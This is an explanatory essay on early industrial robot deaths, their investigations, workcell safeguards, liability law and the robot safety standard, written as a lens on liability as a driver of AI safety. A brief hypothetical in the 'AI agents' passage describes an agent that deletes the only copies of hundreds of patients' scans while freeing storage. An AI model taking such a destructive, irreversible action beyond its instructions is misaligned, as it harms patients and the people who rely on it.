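# Early industrial robot deaths and what they show about liability as a driver of AI safety

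## Robots, workcells and the ways an injury can change a design

An industrial robot is a mechanical arm that can be reprogrammed to move parts or tools in different ways. About 48,000 were in use at the end of 1982, including some 31,900 in Japan and 6,300 in the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, reprinted these industry survey figures in *Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984) and cautioned that countries counted robots differently. Many of the first robots took over hot, dangerous or monotonous jobs, such as unloading die-casting machines and spot-welding car bodies. They also introduced a new kind of accident, in which an arm following its program exactly crushed a worker against a pole or a neighbouring machine.

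In the late 1970s an industrial robot usually had only a rail around it, or nothing at all, but by the late 1990s it usually stood in a fenced cell with a gate that stopped the machine when someone opened it. People often credit this change to the death of Robert Williams, who was killed by a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, and to the $10 million verdict that followed. Engineers, government investigators and insurers also have a claim to some of the credit.

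### How a robot moved

A robot of the period had three main parts. The controller, usually built around a microcomputer, stored the program and directed the motion. The manipulator was the arm, with electric motors, hydraulics or compressed air to drive its joints. The end-effector was the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the end of the arm, which buyers usually had to get separately. A workcell is a robot together with the machines, guards and controls around it. So one company designed the arm, and often another chose its tool and the equipment around it.

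Workers programmed most robots by demonstrating the motions. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1982) describes a method in which someone moves the arm to each position in turn and the controller records where the joints are. The finished program is a list of those positions, with signals such as "close the gripper" attached to some of them. It contains no loops, conditions or calculations.

In an example from *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a welder at a shoe-machinery plant in Massachusetts programmed a robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held control panel wired to the robot's controller. He used directional buttons to move the arm to the start and end of a weld, recorded each position, and entered a command to weld a straight line between them. After he had programmed a dozen welds this way, the robot could repeat the sequence on every frame he clamped down. It had no sensors for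 its surroundings. If a frame had been half an inch out of place, the robot would have left a useless blob of metal instead of a joint. If a clamp or a person's forearm had been in the way, it would have tried to weld through it.

The work envelope is all the space a robot's moving parts can reach. It is usually larger than the space any one program uses, and it includes the area behind the machine. In July 1984, a robot at an American die-casting plant pinned an operator between its back end and a steel pole. He apparently thought that spot was safe, according to *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal institute that researches workplace hazards.

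Even experienced operators had trouble telling why a robot arm was standing still. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, repeated a Japanese list of five possible reasons: someone had hit the emergency stop, someone had paused the arm, a part had failed, the software was holding it until some condition was met, or the job was over. The software hold was dangerous because it ended without anyone touching a control. Lozano-Perez noted that programs commonly held the arm until an outside signal came, for instance when a new part broke a light beam at a feeder. *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, describes an operator who adjusted a welding robot without switching it off. A moving part hit him in the head when the next batch of work arrived.

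People also misjudged pauses. In an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, a robot dropped a part beneath its arm, and students rated the hazard of picking it up during pauses of up to four seconds. They rated pauses of three and four seconds completely safe at every arm speed, though Nagamachi thought that even these would be unsafe in a real plant. Helander and Karwan were wary of the result, since students in a laboratory had little reason to be afraid. Their own visit to a factory that welded computer cabinets provides better evidence. About thirty times a day, an operator interrupted the robot and reached in to clean the welding tip while too far away to reach the emergency stop. The cell had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedure (cutting a machine's power and locking it off before anyone goes in), and the painted line around the envelope had faded. The operators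 reported no accidents but recalled a close call, when a power disruption during programming sent the arm suddenly downwards.

People often stood within a robot's reach, with its power on, while teaching it, so standards set a low speed limit for this work. One Japanese limit, 14 centimetres a second, came from an experiment in which eleven people pressed a button to raise the arm and saw it move towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to let go of the button. Adding two standard deviations to allow for slow reactions gives 1.42 seconds, in which an arm at that speed travels about 20 centimetres. The American standard of 1986 allowed 25 centimetres a second, which Helander and Karwan called "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm travels about 35 centimetres in the same time.

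### What the law offered an injured worker

An American worker injured by a robot turned first to workers' compensation, the insurance that state law requires most employers to carry and that pays whether or not anyone was at fault. It covers medical bills and part of lost wages. According to OTA's *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), states generally replaced two-thirds of wages up to a ceiling and usually paid nothing for pain and suffering. In exchange for this coverage, the worker generally cannot sue the employer, a bar known as the exclusive remedy rule. Nearly all states make an exception for deliberate injury, and a minority let workers sue an employer that also made the product that hurt them.

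The bar protects only the employer, so the worker can sue the company that made the machine. By one estimate for 1978, work-related cases made up 11 percent of product liability awards but 44 percent of the money.

A plaintiff could argue negligence, which requires a duty to protect people from harm, a failure to meet it, an injury, and a close enough causal link between the failure and the injury. Strict product liability does not require a failure of care. Its standard American text was section 402A, a model rule that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, endorsed in 1965 and that the vast majority of states have since adopted. The section, reprinted in CALI's open casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller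 took every possible care.

The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design or a missing warning. For a robot, that could mean a cracked valve, an arm that the programmer cannot stop from where he has to stand, or a manual with no warning that the rear end swings. Section 402A also required that the product reach the user "without substantial change", which was hard for plaintiffs to show when the machine left its maker without a gripper or a fence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* superseded the section in 1998. Under the newer text, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe, so in practice the plaintiff has to identify a safer design.

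### Four routes from an injury to a new design

An injury changes a design only if someone with both a reason and the power to act learns of it.

An injury can change a design most directly when industry responds on its own. Plant engineers see the injury or near miss before anyone else, and they can move a fence without waiting for an order. The robot's maker hears from its customers and can change the arm or its controls. Each company pays for its own changes and recovers what it can through its prices. What one firm learns may spread to others through a consensus standard. A committee of makers, users and others writes this technical standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

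OTA valued such standards as sources of information but expected little else from them. Antitrust law discouraged trade associations from punishing members who ignored a standard, so a firm that complied could not count on its rivals to do the same. Committees also tended to agree on what their members already did. Of the 29 members of the committee on abrasive blasting, 14 represented manufacturers and trade associations and one represented labour. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) wrote in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, the NIOSH report on the 1984 death, that robotics research had done a great deal for accuracy and reliability but considerably less for worker safety.

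The maker learns from a lawsuit's complaint, document exchange and expert testimony how its machine hurt someone and what the plaintiff's experts would have built instead. The maker or its liability insurer pays. The maker can then change every unit it sells from that day on, which no single employer can do, but it does not control the factory floor. OTA saw a basic limit in such suits, which leave out the employer even where the employer was best placed to prevent the injury.

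The county coroner reported the 1984 death to a federal programme that collects deaths involving products, and the programme passed the case to NIOSH. About a month after the accident, an epidemiologist and two engineers visited the plant. By December NIOSH had used this single case to develop advice on gates, backup sensors and clearances, and had asked company managers, robot designers, trade-journal editors and safety inspectors to act on it. Taxpayers paid for the inquiry, and anyone who took the advice paid for the changes. NIOSH could only recommend changes, and its team got into the plant because the employer cooperated. OSHA has the power to compel employers, through workplace inspections and fines. Under the "general duty clause" of its founding statute, it can also cite an employer for a recognized serious hazard that no specific rule covers. Those duties fall on employers, so they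 would affect a robot's maker mainly through what its customers ordered.

Insurers see claims from many plants. Those that sold workers' compensation also sent loss-control specialists to inspect workplaces and advise on preventing injuries. OTA cited an estimate that about 8,600 of these specialists made some 1.5 million visits in 1983, although an unknown share of the visits served only to set premiums. An insurer cannot move a fence itself, but it can give advice and charge higher premiums. Clients who disliked the advice could switch insurers, and OTA suspected that this led insurers to soften it.

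An employer's injuries affect its insurance price through experience rating, which bases the premium partly on the employer's own past claims, usually those of the last three years. Most firms were too small for it. By a 1972 estimate, 85 percent of companies, with about 15 percent of the workforce, paid rates based on their industry's average. Ashford, an MIT researcher, estimated that experience-rated firms made up 14 percent of employers and had about 70 percent of employees. A large car plant therefore paid for at least some of its own injuries, while a small shop mostly shared the cost with the rest of its industry. The robot's maker has a separate product liability policy, and an insurer that raised the price of that policy or refused to renew it would put pressure on the maker to change the robot's design.

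### When a mechanism counts as a cause

These routes overlap. In 1987 OSHA told its inspectors that they could use the robot industry's own consensus standard to evaluate safety, and such standards also play a part in liability suits. A new fence around a robot may therefore have several plausible causes. A mechanism drove a change only if the change came after it, was made by someone it influenced, and would otherwise have come later or not at all.

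A verdict cannot have caused a design change that came before it, but the threat of liability may still have prompted the change. A maker may redesign a robot because it fears a suit that nobody has filed, and Section 402A was in place well before 1979.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, as the die-casting plant shows. Before the accident, its robot stood behind two horizontal rails with gaps at either end, one of them 32 inches wide. Sanderson and colleagues reported that the company afterwards put up a cyclone fence that covered the gaps. The company had the power to build the fence and did so after the death, but that order of events does not show why. State officials had already investigated when the NIOSH team arrived, and managers who had just lost an operator probably did not need an official to tell them about the gap. The fence also did not change the robot, which had kept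 pressing against the man's chest after it stalled. Only a change to the controls could fix that, and one American manufacturer had by then developed a system that reversed the arm when it met an unexpected obstruction.

### AI agents

The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space, and it deletes the only copies of several hundred patients' scans. The developer can change how the agent behaves everywhere it is used, while the hospital, as the deployer, can change which files it can access.

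## The early deaths, 1979 to 1984

### Robert Williams, Flat Rock, January 1979

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored its castings in a five-storey machine, where one-ton carts used mechanical arms to shelve and retrieve parts. The machine had apparently been reporting wrong part counts, so someone asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts himself. While he was on the rack, a cart's arm hit him in the head. These details come from trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press story about the $10 million verdict against the machine's maker, a division of Litton Industries. The family's lawyers also said the machine had been working too slowly.

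Judge Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, wrote for the Michigan Court of Appeals that Williams had entered the third level of the store to investigate a malfunction, and that a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The two accounts are compatible, since a wrong count is a malfunction, but the court gives the date as 26 January 1979 and the Associated Press gives 25 January, which later accounts tend to use.

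The two sides in the lawsuit also disagreed about what should have protected Williams, although in both accounts the carts could still move while a man was in the rack. The family claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton alleged that it had supplied a lockout system, but that Ford had let Williams in while the system was off and had never sent him to Litton's training.

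It is debatable whether a robot killed Williams. The court called the place a "robotic storage area", but the machine only stored and fetched castings. In their article on the 1984 death, Sanderson and colleagues used a trade association's definition that requires a robot to be able to perform "a variety of tasks", which the carts would probably not meet. That may be why CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* called the 1984 death the first documented case in the United States. CDC may also not have heard of the Williams case, although the Associated Press had reported the verdict eleven months before the 1984 death.

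### Kenji Urada, Akashi, July 1981

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old repairman, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. The authorities did not announce the death until December. According to the news reports that followed, he had gone to check a malfunctioning robot and jumped over a barrier that would have cut the power if he had opened it. He then accidentally started the robot, and its arm pinned him against the machine next to it. His co-workers did not know how to stop it. According to the same reports, Kawasaki later put man-high fences around the plant's other two robots, so it is unclear what kind of barrier Urada could have jumped.

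Japanese safety specialists describe the accident differently. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a review for a government-funded study, Fujimori writes that Urada was inspecting and servicing the equipment around the robot after a fault when the arm pressed on his back and ruptured his internal organs. He does not mention a fence or a jump. Fujimori, who used to run a safety-training centre in Tokyo, treats the case as typical of accidents in which a worker steps in to fix a fault and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation.

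*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a study from the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute, may fill in the missing steps. It described a worker who noticed trouble in a shaving machine, which finishes gears and ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two machines, adjusted the shaving machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been waiting behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the shaving machine.

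The study gives no name, date or factory, so identifying the man as Urada is a guess, but the task and the blow from behind match Fujimori's account. If this was Urada, the start that newspapers called accidental was the last step of the repair, which he carried out within the arm's reach.

It is unclear from the two Japanese sources whether he climbed over anything. The press details could all be true if the original barrier was low and the later fences were tall. He may therefore have jumped over the barrier, but this is unconfirmed and would not explain why the arm moved.

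### The other Japanese deaths

Sanderson and colleagues listed four deaths in Japan, taken from a 1983 article in an American safety magazine. A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. A second man climbed over a conveyor to remove a faulty part, and a robot squeezed him to death. A third stepped between a robot and a planer, switched the robot back on before he was clear, and died against the planer. The fourth was standing within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it, and the arm pushed him into the fixture holding the workpiece.

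The first of these resembles the press version of Urada's death, and the third resembles the shaving-machine case. If both describe Urada's death, he appears twice on the American list. The CDC report mentions only two Japanese cases.

Kawaguchi and colleagues apparently also described the conveyor and welding accidents, in more detail, though they identified their cases only as accidents causing death or injury. The man on the conveyor had climbed up while the robot was standing still. He was lifting the defective part with both hands when, they thought, a limit switch tripped and signaled the robot to continue. The man at the welding robot had gone in to explain the machine to two coworkers, and the operator pressed the start button without checking that he had come out.

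In all three of their cases, the victim entered the robot's work area while the robot was stationary, and it started unexpectedly. A person pressing a button can start a robot, and so can a part touching a switch or a signal from a neighboring machine. The researchers also pointed out that a slow arm is dangerous when it comes from behind, because the victim has no chance to get away.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the four Japanese deaths with the 1984 death in Michigan and found five shared features. The victims were experienced and trained. They entered the robot's reach to fix what they thought was a problem, which broke an existing safety rule, whether they knew it or not. In each case, the robot hit the victim from behind and crushed them against another piece of equipment.

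The last two features are well supported and also fit Williams's death. The others fit less closely. If the welding death is the one in the Japanese files, the man who died was giving a demonstration, and the operator made the fatal mistake. Williams was doing what he had been asked to do and broke no rule that anyone has described. Litton maintained that he had no training. The paper also cautions that it covers only five cases.

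### The Michigan die-casting operator, July 1984

The best-documented of the early deaths took place at a car-industry supplier with about 280 employees, which had automated two of its 24 die-casting machines. The robot was a Unimate. Its American manufacturer also licensed designs to Kawasaki, which used them to build the robot that killed Urada. According to Etherton and Collins (1990), in *Working with robots*, the employer bought the Unimate used and designed the layout and safeguards without the manufacturer's help. The robot took over a person's job in an existing production cell. About once a minute, it took a casting from the die-casting machine, dipped it in a quench tank and placed it in a press that trimmed off the waste.

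The rails were metal pipes, the upper one at waist height, and ran along only two sides of the robot's work envelope. They had a gate with an interlock, a switch that stopped the robot when the gate opened. A person could also walk in through two gaps without triggering the interlock. The gap between the gate and the die-casting machine was 32 inches wide, about the width of a household door, and the one at the other end was 19 inches. The cell had no working light curtain, pressure mat or other sensor to detect a person inside.

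It did have a "safety pole", a steel post four inches thick that the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed.

The operator was 34 and had worked in die casting for fifteen years, but he had finished the manufacturer's one-week robot course only three weeks before the accident. Sanderson and colleagues reported that many at the plant thought him among the most adept with its two robots. Etherton and Collins classed him as a "newly-trained operator with limited experience", although Collins had also helped to write the earlier article.

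On Saturday 21 July, at about 1 p.m., he went into the robot's work envelope while the robot was running. Nobody saw him go in, so nobody knows whether he climbed the rails or used a gap. He had an air hose, and his co-workers thought he was blowing scrap metal off the floor. The hose was attached outside the envelope but could reach any part of it. According to the CDC report, another employee usually did this cleaning, with the robot on hold.

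As the robot turned, its back end caught him against the pole. The robot stalled but kept pushing on his chest because its programmed movement was not complete. The operator of the next machine could not see where he was caught, and heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look.

According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, workers could not move the robot with its teach pendant, so someone fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the man. Etherton and Collins estimated that he had been trapped for about 30 minutes. His heart and breathing had stopped, and he died of brain damage five days later. He had no outward signs of crushing, and X-rays of his bones and organs were normal, so the time he spent under pressure may have mattered more than the force of the impact.

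Besides putting up its new fence, which was six feet high, the company removed the pole.

The pole guarded against a runaway arm, but it also created a gap where the robot could crush someone. Neither the operator nor the managers had recognised this danger. Without the pole, the moving back of the robot might still have hit him, but it would not have had a pole to crush him against. Sanderson and colleagues advised against using such poles at all. They also saw a wider problem in companies buying robots without safeguards and having to add their own.

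### What people were doing when robots hurt them

Too few people died to show reliably which jobs were dangerous, but two early collections of accidents help. The Swedish one covers 36 injuries, 28 of them from robots that handled parts. According to a summary by Sanderson and colleagues, 15 happened while someone was repairing, programming or setting up the robot and 14 during normal operation. The summary does not give the hours spent on each, but a production robot normally spends far more time running than under repair, so an hour of repair or programming was probably much riskier than an hour of production.

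The Japanese collection is harder to use because the American and Japanese accounts of it conflict. Sanderson and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by Sugimoto, described 18 accidents that caused injury and named unauthorised entry as an important factor. The 1982 Japanese study, which Sugimoto co-wrote, also has 18 cases, but Kawaguchi and colleagues called them near misses reported in a survey. The two sets are almost certainly the same. Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed 11.2 percent of the near misses to people approaching the robot carelessly, and CDC, citing Sugimoto, gave the same figure for the share of Japanese injuries that involved unauthorised entry.

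The 11.2 percent is two of the 18 cases. Fourteen others were malfunctions of the robot or the equipment around it, twelve during teaching, test runs, manual operation, inspection or repair and two during normal running. The Japanese cases therefore provide little evidence that people were hurt mainly by entering areas where they should not have been. In Sweden, unauthorised entry accounted for 5.1 percent of injuries, according to CDC.

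People went in so often partly because the machines kept breaking down. Kawaguchi and colleagues cited a 1981 survey by a Japanese engineering magazine in which about 75 percent of robots averaged less than 1,000 hours between failures, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work. Nearly 29 percent averaged less than 100 hours. One car plant reported more than ten incidents a year in which a robot moved unexpectedly. Workers were also reluctant to use the emergency stop, because on a large production line it could halt everything else.

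This helps to explain why so many of the victims were experienced. Fixing a jammed part or a wrong count takes someone who knows the equipment, and that person has to work within the arm's reach. Williams and Urada both died dealing with faults, as did the man on the conveyor. The Michigan operator fits this explanation less well, because he was apparently only tidying up. The pattern has lasted, at least in Japan, where Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents still happened most often when people entered the robot's area for maintenance and inspection. The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of workplace deaths, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, includes a temporary worker who leaned in to check welding equipment in June 2025. A transfer robot trapped him against it, and he died the following January.

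### The victim's behaviour and the layout

NIOSH concluded that the major factor in the Michigan death "may have been the behavior of the victim". Several facts support this conclusion. The man had just taken a course that taught him not to enter the robot's work area while it was running. Co-workers had seen him inside before and warned him. The robot would have stopped if he had used the gate. A better barrier might not have kept him out, since some workers climb over fences, as Sanderson and colleagues noted. Such judgments were common at the time. In May 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, cited the 1981 Japanese death and blamed most robot mishaps on human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

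But his behaviour explains only why he was inside. The layout let him walk in without stopping the robot, and the pole gave the robot something to crush him against. The robot could not back off when it met a person, and his co-workers could not release him with the first pendant. Changing any one of these might have saved him even if he had ignored every warning. The warnings were also about entering in general, and nobody could have told him about the danger behind the robot because nobody at the plant had noticed it.

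The investigators' recommendations fit poorly with their conclusion, because they began with fences and interlocked gates and only then moved on to training and discipline. Yet NIOSH left the two gaps out of its public alert in December 1984. It wrote that the man had apparently gone "over, through, or around" a safety rail, which sounds more reckless than walking through an opening as wide as a door.

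Kawaguchi and colleagues had taken a different view two years earlier. They found that makers were leaving safety to users instead of building robots that were safe in themselves. They argued that people should not bear the whole burden of avoiding danger, and that robots should detect someone approaching and respond safely.

A later American death was close to a direct test of relying on workers to behave safely. Etherton and Collins described a 51-year-old man who had worked for nine years with a robot that loaded starter-motor frames into milling machines. The arm once hit him on the back of the head and knocked him down while he was inside the cell. His employer added a folding gate with an interlock and told him again to stop the robot before going in. But only half of the gate had the interlock, and two openings in the barrier had no guard. Ten months after the first incident, in October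 1986, he went in again while the robot was running. It knocked him backwards onto a conveyor and pressed on his chest until he suffocated.

He had far more experience than the Michigan operator, as well as a recent instruction and a painful reminder, but these were not enough to keep him safe. This time the employer closed the openings and also changed the controls so that the robot lost power automatically if the arm took too long to complete a movement. A similar time limit might have stopped the Michigan robot from pushing long before anyone noticed the hissing hose.

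## How the workcell changed, and the case that industry did it by itself

A well-guarded American robot cell of the late 1990s had a fence, an interlocked gate, and light beams or pressure mats where parts went in and out. While someone taught the robot from inside the fence, the arm moved slowly and stopped if they let go of a switch they were holding. Engineers had already used most of these devices on presses and machine tools, so the question is why robot users adopted them, and why they didn't do so sooner.

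### How the safeguards work and how they fail

Robots did force one change in guarding. On an ordinary machine the dangerous parts are inside, and from about 1970 British safety inspectors had encouraged factories to fit guards close around them. A robot moves through open space, so a close guard would be in its way. Neil Percival, who managed standards for a British machine-tool research body, concluded that robot users had to return to the older method of fencing off the whole area at a distance. *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies* (Jones, 1986), a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, collects his advice and that of other specialists.

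The weakest barrier is the awareness rail, a low railing or hanging chain that marks the edge of the danger area. A person can climb over it, crawl under it or step around it. In 1987, OSHA accepted awareness rails only where the hazard was minimal and a proper fence was not feasible. The waist-high pipes around the Michigan die-casting robot would not have met that standard.

A fixed fence can be removed only with tools. It keeps out passers-by but doesn't suit a machine that jams often, because the person clearing the jams will want a quicker way in. An interlocked gate provides that access, and opening it should stop both the robot and the machines around it. To restart them, someone has to close the gate and press a separate switch outside the fence, so a gate that swings shut behind a worker cannot set the arm moving.

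The simplest interlock is a single switch on the gate, which a worker can tape down. One British car maker in Jones's study fitted two switches at the hinge of every gate. Opening the gate pressed one and released the other, so a worker had to tamper with each in a different way to defeat the interlock.

The wiring behind the switch can also fail. In a fail-safe circuit, the robot runs only while current flows, so a broken wire stops it. But if the contacts of a relay weld together, the current keeps flowing after the gate opens. The remedy is two separate stopping channels, either of which can cut the power, and a monitor that prevents a restart if they disagree. American standards writers call this "control reliable" circuitry. According to *Reflecting on Robot Safety* (Fryman, 2002), most older robots had only one channel, although an owner could add a second from outside. Fryman directed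 standards at the Robotic Industries Association, the American trade body.

Where people load parts by hand, a gate would slow the work, so the cell needs a device that detects a person. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the machine when something breaks a beam, and a pressure mat does the same when someone steps on it. Both stop the robot only after the person has started to enter, so they have to be far enough from the arm that it stops before the person can reach it.

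OSHA's rule for mechanical power presses, the machines that stamp metal parts, has a simple formula for that distance:

D = 63 × T

D is the minimum distance in inches from the curtain to the hazard, 63 inches a second (1.6 metres a second) is the assumed speed of a hand, and T is the stopping time in seconds. If a robot takes half a second to stop after a beam breaks, including the time the curtain and controls take to react, the curtain must stand more than 31.5 inches (80 centimetres) from the nearest point that the arm, its tool or the part it carries can reach. If worn brakes increase the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, the distance rises to 44.1 inches, and a curtain left at the old distance is more than a foot too close. The sensor's delay counts as stopping time, so a mat that takes a tenth of a second to respond adds 6.3 inches.

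A light curtain also stops detecting a person who has walked all the way through it, however far it is from the robot. The Machine Tools Trades Association (MTTA), a British industry group, therefore advised in 1982 that the robot should stay stopped until someone reset the device by hand. It recommended curtains and mats only as a supplement to fences, and warned that nobody should be able to step over a mat.

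An emergency stop works only if someone can reach it, and cutting the power can itself be dangerous. In five of the six factories Jones studied, the robots sank slowly when they lost power and could have trapped a person underneath. OSHA recommended stopping the arm with brakes instead, because a sudden loss of power can also make a gripper fling its load.

These safeguards help little while a worker is teaching the robot, because the worker is inside the fence with it and the power is on. For this situation there is the enabling switch, or "dead man's control", which lets the arm move only while the worker holds the switch. A frightened person may clench instead of letting go, so a later, three-position type stops the arm when the worker either releases the switch or squeezes it hard. The arm also has to move slowly during teaching, at no more than 250 millimetres a second under the American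 standard, but specialists disagreed about whether the programmer should choose the slow speed or the machine should impose it.

For lockout, OSHA wanted each robot to have its own circuit breaker that workers could lock only in the "off" position. Workers also had to release energy stored in springs and hydraulic systems. Lockout is the surest protection during repairs, but it is useless for teaching the robot or diagnosing faults that appear only when it is moving.

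### The American standard

The Robotic Industries Association, founded in 1974 and now part of the Association for Advancing Automation, sponsored R15.06, the American consensus standard for robots. The association has worked on robot safety standards since 1982, according to Franklin's *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards*, and a proposed text existed by 1984. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that approves national standards, issued the first edition, *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, on 13 June 1986.

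It was 15 pages long and covered how to build, install, safeguard, test and start up a robot, and how to train the people who worked with it. ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* catalogue entry shows that the 1992 edition had a similar scope but dealt separately with rebuilt or remanufactured robots. That edition also seems to have relied on risk assessment, in which the user identifies the hazards of a particular cell and chooses safeguards to match. In response to users' comments on it, the committee offered a fixed sequence of safeguarding steps in 1999 as an alternative for those who did not want to make their own assessment.

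The 1999 edition grew to 75 pages. American Machinist reported that more than 50 people worked on it over four years, but did not break that number down by employer. The standard set performance requirements for safety devices. A mat, for instance, had to detect a 30-kilogram weight on a disc 80 millimetres wide, placed anywhere on its surface. New cells needed two separate stopping circuits, one for the emergency stop and the other for signals from gates, curtains and mats. The standard also treated teaching a robot separately from checking the finished program, which a worker may need to watch at full speed.

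The industry's own rules also set a minimum for existing cells for the first time. A person's entry into the robot's space now had to interrupt its automatic cycle, whatever the standard had been when the owner installed the cell. From then on, twenty years after Robert Williams died, a bare rail no longer met the rules, even around an old robot.

The committee argued over old equipment more than anything else. Fryman recalled that one camp "did not want to look back", while the other thought owners who had ignored the previous standard did not deserve "another 'free ride'". Under the compromise, existing cells had to meet the new standard, but the robots in them had to meet only the one in force when they were made. This was because parts such as hard stops, which physically limit how far a joint can turn, are easy to design into a new arm but sometimes impossible to add to an old one. Owners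 typically replaced or upgraded a cell every five to seven years anyway, so they could spread the cost. Makers got two years to redesign their products and sell off old stock, and the last deadline passed in June 2002. Those who wanted less retrofitting also won concessions during the drafting. The summary of the Robotic Industries Association's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999) describes a second review that "further limits" what owners of existing systems might have to do.

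*ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety* (Fryman, 2005) reported that more than 12,000 copies of the standard were in circulation by October 2005. This is good evidence that companies wanted to know what the standard contained, but weaker evidence that they followed it.

ISO, the international standards body, published the first edition of its own robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992. Its mid-1980s draft had borrowed major sections from the British trade guidance. When ISO rewrote the standard, it used the 1999 edition of the American standard as the basis (Fryman 2010, *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised*; Nelson Shea 2012, *ANSI/RIA R15.06 in Revision*). The United States sent a delegation to all of the working group's first 25 meetings. ISO published the part for robot makers in 2006 and the part for companies that build cells in 2011. The Americans then adopted both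 parts as their own 2012 edition.

The current edition dates from October 2025 and runs to 403 pages, including a separate part for companies that use robots. ANSI lists cybersecurity among the edition's new subjects, since an intruder in the network could now defeat a safeguard. It also counts sensors and scanners, as well as fences, as ways to mark off a protected space. Industry still leads the drafting. PLC Masters' *ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025*, a vendor's blog post, names a safety consultant from Honda as chair of the American drafting group and a manager from the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman as vice-chair.

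### Industry's own reasons

The argument that industry did all this by itself starts with the production time lost to stoppages. Jones spent much of 1983 in six British factories that had 84 robots, more than 7 percent of the country's total. He collected records of interruptions to production in four of the factories. There were 5,602 in 5,844.5 hours, or nearly one an hour, and they took up 20.8 percent of production time. More than half required someone to reset equipment, and about a quarter required adjustment or cleaning. Most were short, but each gave someone a reason to approach a machine that might start again.

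A factory in this position gains from a cell that people can enter quickly and safely. The car maker with the double gate switches had two large lines of spot-welding robots, which stopped more often than any others in the study, at about 1.4 and 1.9 times an hour. But each lost less than a fifth of its time, because trained maintenance workers were always at hand and could get in and out safely. Another vehicle factory had a line of twelve arc-welding robots behind sheet-steel fencing that nobody could see through. That line stopped less often, about 1.2 times an hour, but lost 31 percent of its time. Arc welding is harder for a robot than spot welding, so the layout explains only part of the gap, but Jones found that poor access made the second line's stoppages worse. On this evidence, even a plant manager who cared only about output would have had reason to pay for good gates.

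Damage to robots and their tools was also expensive. A plastics factory enclosed its two robots in wire mesh on all sides and overhead, then kept adding safeguards, mostly to protect equipment worth more than £100,000. Several factories protected their welding tools with a switch that would stop the robot if the tool hit anything, including a worker's head.

Large buyers had the means to spread such practices, because a robot maker can ignore a voluntary standard more easily than its largest customers' purchasing terms. General Motors had its own robot safety standards, which *Safeguarding Industrial Robots* (Lauck, 1984) presented in a safety magazine two years before the first edition of R15.06. They covered machines with lifting capacities from a few pounds to a ton. Ford helped run a two-day seminar on robot safety in Britain in 1982, and its European arm wrote a technical report on light-beam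 guards that later became a chapter in a book on robot safety.

The MTTA, a trade association, issued guidance in 1982 that Jones describes as largely a collection of the experiences of companies that already used many robots. Trade unions had no part in writing it. The guidance recommended fences two metres high, interlocked gates, slow teaching speeds and written permits for anyone going inside. Japan had a robot safety standard by 1983 and West Germany had guidelines by 1984. Percival was surprised at how similar the national documents were, since each country had written its own. The countries had different courts and regulators, so their engineers were probably responding to the dangers of the robots rather than to the law. But the engineers read each other's papers and met at the same conferences, so the documents were less independent than they look.

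The timing also supports the industry view. The British guidance and the American association's first standards work both date from 1982, the year before the $10 million verdict in the Williams case, so neither can have been a response to the verdict, although both came after Williams's death.

### What the six factories did

The guidance was less widely followed than this account suggests. Of the six factories, only an aircraft maker clearly used the MTTA document when planning its cells. The Michigan plant where the death occurred still had its safety pole in 1984, a year after a safety specialist named Stowe had warned against using posts to limit a robot's motion because they "merely add more (trapping) points".

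Engineers made most of the decisions in Jones's factories, as the industry view predicts. At the large car maker, production and plant engineers designed the cells and a safety department inspected them. At the plastics factory, the works manager and a senior engineer did the job themselves. Headquarters seldom took part, and workers' safety representatives usually heard about the robots only when the plans were finished. The representatives knew little about robots, and only the plastics factory had trained them.

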